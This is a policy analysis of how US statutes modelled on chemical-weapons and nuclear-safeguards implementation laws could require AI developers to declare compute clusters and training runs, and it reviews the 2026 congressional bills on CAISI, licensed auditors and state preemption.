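A company that wilfully refuses to file a report or keep records faces a civil penalty, originally up to $5,000 for each violation. The limit for blocking an inspection was originally $25,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. Inflation adjustments have raised these limits to $9,624 and $48,119, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The limits did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

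A knowing violation can also bring a criminal fine and up to a year in prison, according to the eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*. The civil penalties would mean little to a large AI developer, so Congress would need to raise them, perhaps by linking them to the value of the cluster. But the Act also lets a federal court order a company to comply, and gives the company a right to a hearing before it pays a civil penalty.

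The confidentiality rules solve a problem common to most of the existing powers, which is how to protect companies' information while still sharing it. The Act exempts confidential business information from freedom of information requests, and an official who wilfully discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to five years. But the government must also give the OPCW and other member countries the information the convention requires. BIS doesn't need the company's consent to do this, and the President doesn't have to make the special finding that section 705 would require.

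Congress allowed BIS to require only the reports that the national authority reasonably needs to give the OPCW the "minimum amount of information" for its work. Officials who want to release confidential information more widely in the national interest must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections.

### Warrants for inspections

The Act requires the government to ask for the owner's consent before an inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. Congress was following the Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, in which the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business had turned away a workplace safety inspector. Under that decision, an agency can obtain a warrant without evidence that the owner has broken the law if it shows that it chose the business under a reasonable, neutral plan.

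For a routine chemical inspection, the government asks a judge for this kind of administrative warrant. It has to show, among other things, that:

- the convention is in force for the United States
- the site has a legal duty to report and is subject to routine inspection
- the OPCW chose it under the convention's procedures
- for most kinds of plant, it has not had more than one routine inspection that year.

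The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, without a hearing for the owner unless the government asks for one. Blocking inspectors who have a warrant is illegal.

A "challenge" inspection is much harder to arrange. Any member of the convention can request one at any site, declared or not, if it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, the Act requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause that somebody has violated the Act. A foreign government might have good evidence, such as a spy's report, but be unwilling to show it to an American judge. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how an American court would handle one.

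An AI law could use the administrative warrant for declared clusters with few changes. Undeclared clusters would be more difficult, as undeclared chemical sites are. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four, including firearms dealers and mines, and refused to add hotels. Data centres would probably not qualify either.

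### What Congress asked for in return

Congress attached conditions that protect companies and the government. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so plant managers have less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will lead to a pollution case. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the company can claim compensation from the United States, and the government must impose sanctions on the foreigners responsible for at least ten years.

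Congress also barred agencies from making contractors waive their constitutional rights for the sake of the convention. If an AI law copied this clause, a federal contract could not require a developer to give up its right to insist on a warrant. That would weaken the contract clauses that might otherwise help an agency check declarations.

Other conditions made the treaty less reliable for other members. The President may refuse an inspection that he thinks could threaten national security, although the convention gives members no general right to refuse. Samples taken in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. Both conditions have a reasonable purpose, but if other countries copied them, the United States would have trouble checking those countries' plants.

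The Arms Control Association reported that even after the rules took effect, Commerce planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted because it was short of money and staff. Commerce also refused to host more than one team at a time. An AI law would need to fund staff who understand data centres, and CAISI's small budget is discouraging.

### The Additional Protocol and its national security exclusion

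The second precedent, the Additional Protocol, is closer to AI in some ways because it covers research, equipment and plans as well as nuclear material. It gives the IAEA more information and access than the agency's older agreements do. Under the US version, the government declares uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment, some research that uses no nuclear material, and general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

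The United States signed the protocol in June 1998. Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006 and, as with chemicals, let the President choose the agencies. President George W. Bush authorised them to issue regulations in Executive Order 13458 in 2008. The reporting work is now divided by who already supervises the site:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear facilities, covers its licensees, such as power reactors and fuel plants.
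- The Energy Department covers its own sites, including national laboratories run by contractors.
- BIS covers most other private locations, such as hard-rock uranium mines and makers of centrifuge parts.

This division of work lets companies deal with an agency that knows them, and the government combines the reports into one national declaration. An AI law could divide the work in the same way, with BIS collecting reports from private companies and the Energy Department reporting on the supercomputers at its laboratories. The law would have to name one agency to find gaps and double counting, especially where a laboratory rents a private cluster.

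Unlike with the chemical treaty, the United States did not let the protocol take effect until its law and regulations were ready.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Senate approval | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Agreement in force for the United States | April 1997 | January 2009 |
| Implementing Act | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| Executive order | June 1999 | February 2008 |
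| BIS reporting rules | December 1999 | October 2008 |
| First declarations under these rules | Spring 2000 | July 2009 |

The protocol's broad national security exclusion lets the United States decline to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to related places and information. The United States decides for itself when the exclusion applies. The 2006 Act also forbids the government to declare to the IAEA any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has such significance.

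The United States could ask for this exclusion because it is one of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, and it had no duty to accept these inspections. It accepted them partly to persuade countries without nuclear weapons to do the same. In an AI treaty, China would presumably demand the same exclusion. The Pentagon has contracts with several leading American developers, so a loosely written exclusion could remove most of the important training runs from both countries' declarations. Excluding particular military projects would be safer than excluding every company or cluster that works for the armed forces.

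Companies worry about leaks from international inspectors, but their own government can also leak sensitive information, as it did under the protocol. Before the first declaration, the President had to send Congress a list of the sites it would cover. In June 2009, the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the 266-page document online. Officials said it contained no classified information, but it included details of hundreds of civilian nuclear sites.

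### Why ratification alone may not bind companies

A ratified AI treaty might not bind companies by itself, even though the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land". The main reason for doubt is *Medellín v. Texas*. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had not told him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate, and the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and about 50 others.

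The Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States internationally. But in the UN Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with such rulings, and the Court read those words as a promise of future action by governments, not as an instruction to judges. Congress passed no law to carry out the ruling, so American courts could not enforce it. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which broke the United States' promise to comply.

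A treaty's wording therefore affects whether Congress must legislate. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to adopt the "necessary measures" under its own constitutional process, which plainly calls for legislation. An AI treaty would probably use similar words. Its drafters could try to make the reporting duty self-executing, but the Senate could still approve the treaty on the condition that the duty is not self-executing. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without a statute, so without one, a company that refused to report might face no punishment.

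*Bond v. United States* (2014) confirmed this for the chemical treaty and added a warning about drafting. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a friend who had become pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a small burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, which makes it a crime to use a "chemical weapon" and defines the term to include almost any toxic chemical used for a purpose that isn't peaceful.

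All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. The majority said that the convention imposed duties only on countries, so the case depended on the Act. It read the Act narrowly because Congress had not clearly said that it wanted to turn local assaults into federal chemical weapons cases. An AI law requiring a report on every model that "could cause serious harm" would invite the same narrow reading. Numerical thresholds for clusters and training runs would make it much clearer whom Congress meant to cover.

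Three justices would have gone further and held that Congress had no constitutional power to punish Bond's conduct. Two of them, Scalia and Thomas, wanted to abandon *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which lets Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. The majority did not revisit that case. The dispute should matter little for AI reporting, since large clusters and commercial AI models are part of interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty.

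### Would an executive agreement change the answer?

Presidents often make international agreements without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. These are called executive agreements, and one could let the United States promise AI declarations much sooner than a treaty would. Whether it would bind companies depends on the source of the President's authority.

If the agreement rested only on the President's constitutional powers, it would probably be a weaker basis for reporting than a treaty. The Supreme Court has let such agreements settle claims against foreign governments, as in *Dames & Moore*. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it also held that the President's agreements on Holocaust-era insurance overrode a California law that made insurers disclose their old policies. An executive agreement can therefore stop a state from demanding reports, but no Supreme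 Court decision appears to have let one create a new federal duty for companies to file them.

An executive agreement can work when a statute already imposes the duties it requires. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury by executive agreement in 2013, without a Senate vote, because the government considered existing law sufficient to carry it out. For AI, the President would need an existing law that requires companies to declare clusters and training runs, and there isn't one.

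Congress could also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary statute, as it did for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited nuclear missiles. This would need a majority in each chamber, and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate, instead of the 67 a treaty needs if every senator votes. The same statute could contain the reporting duty, the penalties and the permission to share information abroad. Companies would then be bound, but by a dedicated statute rather than by the agreement itself.

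### Which clauses would carry over to AI?

Neither statute covers AI. The chemical Act applies to people who make, use or trade chemicals covered by the convention, and the nuclear Act is tied to the Additional Protocol. BIS could not require reports on training runs under either Act by revising a reporting form, but Congress could reuse much of their text in a law on AI reporting.

| Clause in the chemical Act | Use in an AI law |
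|---|---|
| The State Department deals with the treaty organisation, and other agencies write the rules | Could stay almost unchanged |
| Reporting duty for each person "located in the United States" | Could stay, and would help to cover foreign owners of American clusters |
| Information goes to the treaty organisation in spite of the secrecy rules | Could stay, with tighter limits for model weights |
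| Consent or a warrant before an inspection | Could stay, with a judge told how the cluster was chosen |
| Declarations of past and expected activities | Would need more frequent deadlines |
| Concentration limits written into the statute | Would need thresholds that an agency can change |
| Most research data closed to inspectors | Would need redrafting |
| Samples may not leave the country | Would need a stricter rule for weights |

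The Act bars inspectors from examining research data unless the convention requires it. This rule is sensible for chemical plants, whose production records usually contain the information inspectors need, so companies can keep their laboratory notebooks private. The same rule can fail for AI developers because a training run is both research and production. Its logs may be the only way to confirm how much computing power the run used, but they may also reveal the methods the company most wants to hide. A law covering AI would have to name the records inspectors could see, such as the start and end times and the number of chips in use, and keep the rest closed.

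Training runs are also harder to check afterwards than chemical production. A plant that makes 500 tonnes of phosgene needs tanks, pipes and deliveries of raw materials, which inspectors can compare with its books. A cluster looks much the same whether it has been training a model or answering customers' questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chemical inspectors often wanted paper records to check against electronic ones, and that some companies had filled in declarations from sales figures instead of production data. An AI law should require developers to create suitable logs during the run and keep them, because nobody could reliably reconstruct them later.

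The yearly schedule would also be too slow, because a company could train and release a model long before its next report was due. The chemical rules for expected and additional activities are a better starting point, since they make companies report some plans in advance.

The rules for model weights need the most careful redrafting. Anyone with a full copy of the weights has the model, whereas a small chemical sample does not give an inspector the factory. A ban on sending samples abroad would therefore not be enough. The law could forbid inspectors to copy weights and let them run agreed tests on the developer's machines. The company could also declare a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights file that changes if the file changes. Inspectors could then confirm that they were testing the declared model without copying it.

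Export law could still hinder inspections, because showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector can count as an export. BIS's regulations have an exception for giving controlled data to chemical inspectors during an inspection, but the State Department's separate rules on military technology do not. An AI law would need its own exception, or the government might invite inspectors to see a model and then have to refuse them access.

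### Could existing powers fill the gap until Congress acts?

A President could arguably sign the agreement, use existing powers to collect the first declarations, and ask Congress for a permanent law afterwards. The chemical treaty gives this argument some support. In May 1999, before Clinton signed his executive order, Commerce added the convention's export rules to its existing export regulations (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention; Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 1999). Commerce later used emergency economic powers to restrict imports.

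But those powers covered trade, and the missing declarations mainly concerned what plants made and used within the United States. Export law would likewise miss AI that companies build and use domestically. The Defense Production Act already contained section 705 in 1997, yet the government does not appear to have used it to meet the treaty's deadline.

The government could still use Section 705 to survey companies and learn which ones a new law should cover and which questions they could answer. However, the section's confidentiality clause would make it risky to send the replies abroad. A temporary system might also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a lasting one.

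The Additional Protocol suggests a safer sequence. The United States could sign an AI agreement, test the forms before ratification, and join only when its statute and regulations were ready. It would then avoid repeating the breach of 1997 to 2000. The other parties might have to wait a long time, however, because the protocol took effect more than ten years after the United States signed it.

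## Bills that would give CAISI a basis in law

CAISI has specialists who could read AI declarations, and Congress could give it the legal power it lacks. In 2026, members of Congress published three main proposals to establish the office in law: the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate, the AI Security and Innovation Act in the House, and a House draft called the Great American AI Act.

Congress could give CAISI a place in statute, more money, or power over companies without making the other two changes, though people who want a stronger CAISI often treat all three as one. Both bills would write CAISI into law but give it no power to demand a report. Only the draft would require companies to report to it, mainly about safety incidents.

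### The three proposals

Senator Todd Young, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on 26 February with one other senator from each party. MeriTalk reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but there is no sign that it has voted on this one. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have CAISI help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices". CAISI would also assess AI systems, using public information and whatever companies chose to provide. The bill gives CAISI's director no new enforcement authority.

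Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has gone further through Congress. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would direct CAISI to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, which it already has in practice. It would deny the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

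Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a draft for comment. They never introduced the whole draft, but in July they turned its part on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
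|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In a Senate committee | Approved by a House committee | Never introduced as a whole |
| CAISI's place | Within NIST | Within NIST, with an optional study of moving it | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| CAISI's main work | Voluntary best practices and testing methods | Voluntary testing agreements and evaluations of American and foreign AI | Evaluations, voluntary standards, incident reports and the licensing of auditors |
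| Funding | No sum in the section on CAISI | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Duty to report to CAISI | None | None | Safety incidents |
| Duty to admit testers | None | None | Private auditors only |

### What a place in statute would change

CAISI exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it. If Congress wrote it into law, a secretary could no longer abolish it or rewrite its mandate in a press statement. The House bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a name a secretary could not change.

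Parts of the House bill would help with problems CAISI had in 2026. The director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy, could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and could decide whether to publish an evaluation. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and no clause protects the director from dismissal, so the White House could still remove one after four days, as it did with Collin Burns. The section on CAISI would also expire five years after enactment, which is a short time for an office with treaty duties.

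For declarations, the confidentiality clauses matter more. Under the Senate bill, only CAISI and the company could see information the company marked confidential. CAISI could share combined figures that did not identify anyone, but could not give the State Department a list of one company's clusters.

The House bill would bar every level of government from using information CAISI receives from a company to regulate that company's related activities. If a developer declared a training run to BIS, and CAISI learned during a voluntary test that the run was twice as large as declared, BIS would probably have to prove the error with other evidence.

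The House bill would let CAISI share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in "foreign adversary" countries, a term that includes China and Russia. This would suit joint testing with the British institute. However, the provision would not clearly cover sharing with a treaty organisation, and it would exclude China, the country whose declarations the United States would most want in exchange for its own.

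### More money

The $20 million a year in the House bill is twice what Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than the amendments proposed.

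Transformer reports that House rules kept the committee from authorising more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even a higher figure would not have guaranteed the money, because an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the funds separately.

The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. This would help CAISI compete with AI companies for staff, though 15 people could not both test every major model and check declarations from the whole industry. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's funding CAISI could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

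A larger budget would let CAISI run more tests on the models it receives, but companies could still refuse to hand over their models.

### What the draft would make companies report

The Great American AI Act draft does contain duties for companies. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, they would have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, if they are "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in revenue
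- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, covering its intended use, restrictions and risks
- tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, far more than those under section 6(b) or the chemical weapons statute. The draft also protects employees who report violations, which could help expose undeclared training runs if Congress required training runs to be declared.

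But the official summary lists no duty to declare a training run before it starts, or to declare a cluster at all. A cloud company that owned an enormous cluster but developed no models would have nothing to file. The report on a new model comes at deployment, which may be months after training, and goes to the public with trade secrets removed. CAISI would therefore learn a good deal about accidents and finished products, but much less about the activities a treaty would probably cover.

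### How licensed auditors would work

The draft relies on private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check the largest developers. CAISI would license them and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Every large developer would have to hire at least one and give it the access to company materials it needs. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own plan and whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It would send its reports to CAISI and could refer violations to the Attorney General. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that audits would take place twice a year and that the draft goes well beyond the audit requirement in a bill Illinois had just passed.

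So a developer would have to have an auditor, but the draft does not require it to carry out the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The summary includes no right for CAISI's own staff to enter a company or test its models. They would depend on what the auditor reported or on a voluntary agreement.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the idea of a competitive market in auditors. Private firms can hire quickly and pay well, which is an advantage over a federal office with a cap on its number of experts. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited.

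The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Assigning auditors would remove much of the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their own. This would matter even more under a treaty, because a foreign government would have little reason to trust an inspector that the company had picked. But if participation is optional, the companies with the most to hide probably won't join.

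### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, keeps the incident reports and the auditors. Under the bill, a model counts as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This fixes a flaw in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, because a developer could not stay under the threshold by counting each stage separately.

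The bill also gives auditors of "very large" developers access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even one used only internally. Export control law offers no comparable power over a model that never leaves the company.

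CAISI's role is less clear than in the June draft, because an under secretary would license the auditors. The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint. The objection is reasonable, because emergency orders and audits will mean little without a properly staffed office to administer them.

### Other bills and the agencies they choose

Other members of Congress have proposed compulsory reporting or testing without giving the job to CAISI.

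| Bill | Agency | What the agency would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Energy Department | On request, a model's code, training data and weights, and details of its training |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce Department | Incident reports and auditors' warnings |
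| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Commerce Department for the rules, NSA for the reviews | The model, with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment |

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to requiring a declaration. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could get another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a similar role, but only for companies that volunteer. The bill is a poor basis for a treaty because the duty is tied to release, so a company that never released its model might have nothing to submit.

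The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions leave out the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

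Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until Congress has created a new federal agency for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could give a new agency exactly the powers a treaty required, but the agency would need staff, offices and regulations before it could collect any information.

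### Should the testers have the power to compel?

Transformer argues that CAISI should have authority as well as expertise. It says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to the office, so its tests have little influence on events such as the June order against Anthropic.

Specialists would also write better rules. People who regularly work with large clusters would probably have noticed that the 2024 proposal did not specify a precision for measuring the clusters' speed. The Food and Drug Administration combines the two roles successfully. Its reviewers understand clinical trials, and they see the full results because a company cannot sell a new drug without their approval.

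Gottheimer also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This argument is persuasive for tests that involve weapons secrets, but it doesn't settle whether CAISI or the NSA should run them.

The opposing argument is that companies would stop being frank with CAISI, and stop giving it access to models with reduced safeguards, if its staff could also fine them. The House bill's ban on regulatory use suggests that its drafters took this risk seriously.

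Aviation offers some support for separating the roles. In the 1970s, pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting confidential reports in 1976 and still runs the system. Separating the roles did not end compulsory reporting, because the FAA kept its own rules requiring it.

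There is also some recent evidence from AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI four months later. Having to report to the state evidently did not stop these companies from cooperating with CAISI, but we don't know how they would have behaved if CAISI had been the enforcer.

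The risk also depends on what the law compels. CAISI's agreements cover models, not computing clusters, so requiring companies to report a cluster's location and size would affect little of what they now share voluntarily. Requiring them to report every worrying test result would be more damaging, because a company could reduce its legal exposure by running fewer tests.

### The developers' own proposals

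Large developers have supported a statutory CAISI since at least 2024, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed an earlier House bill to create an AI center, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

Anthropic has since given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The framework behind the draft would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

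The draft would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one it received in June. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could soon cause a disaster that did more than $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously hurt more than 50 people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a strict standard, but it is also asking Congress for reporting duties that would bind it, which weakens the claim that any compulsion would end cooperation. Baker Botts mentions no duty to declare clusters or training runs.

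### The dispute over state laws

Developers want one national rule partly to avoid following many state rules. This has made federal reporting requirements harder to pass, because most of the leading bills combine new duties with preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a simpler measure, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. It would have kept state laws on the use of AI and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still signed a letter against the draft. Some Republicans also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter",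 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but that she had not released the text as of 29 November.

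Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a developer shouldn't have to report the same incident in several formats with different deadlines. Opponents can reply that a weak federal law would leave the public with less protection than some states already provide. A statute limited to treaty declarations could avoid most of this dispute, since it could require reports on clusters and training runs without overriding any state safety law.

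### What the November elections change

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Members would have to reintroduce it, even if a committee had approved it unanimously.

Obernolte hoped in late November to pass his summer bill before that date, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year, which matches the June draft. He has little time, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues relay a report that her revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The requirement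 could give the government some information about training, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to it.

Other Democrats interested in compulsory reporting will have more influence. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, will join the House leadership and is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair. Her February bill relied on voluntary standards, but a framework she published in October would require developers to report serious incidents promptly.

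The President can still veto any bill Congress passes. If all 100 senators and 435 representatives voted, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the present count, 31 more votes in the House. Even before a veto, they would usually need four Republican senators to end debate. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies when the June draft appeared. In February, the White House had opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days.

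A reporting duty might have a better chance of passing inside a bill the President needs, such as the annual defense bill or a spending law. Congress passed the chemical weapons statute that way in 1998.
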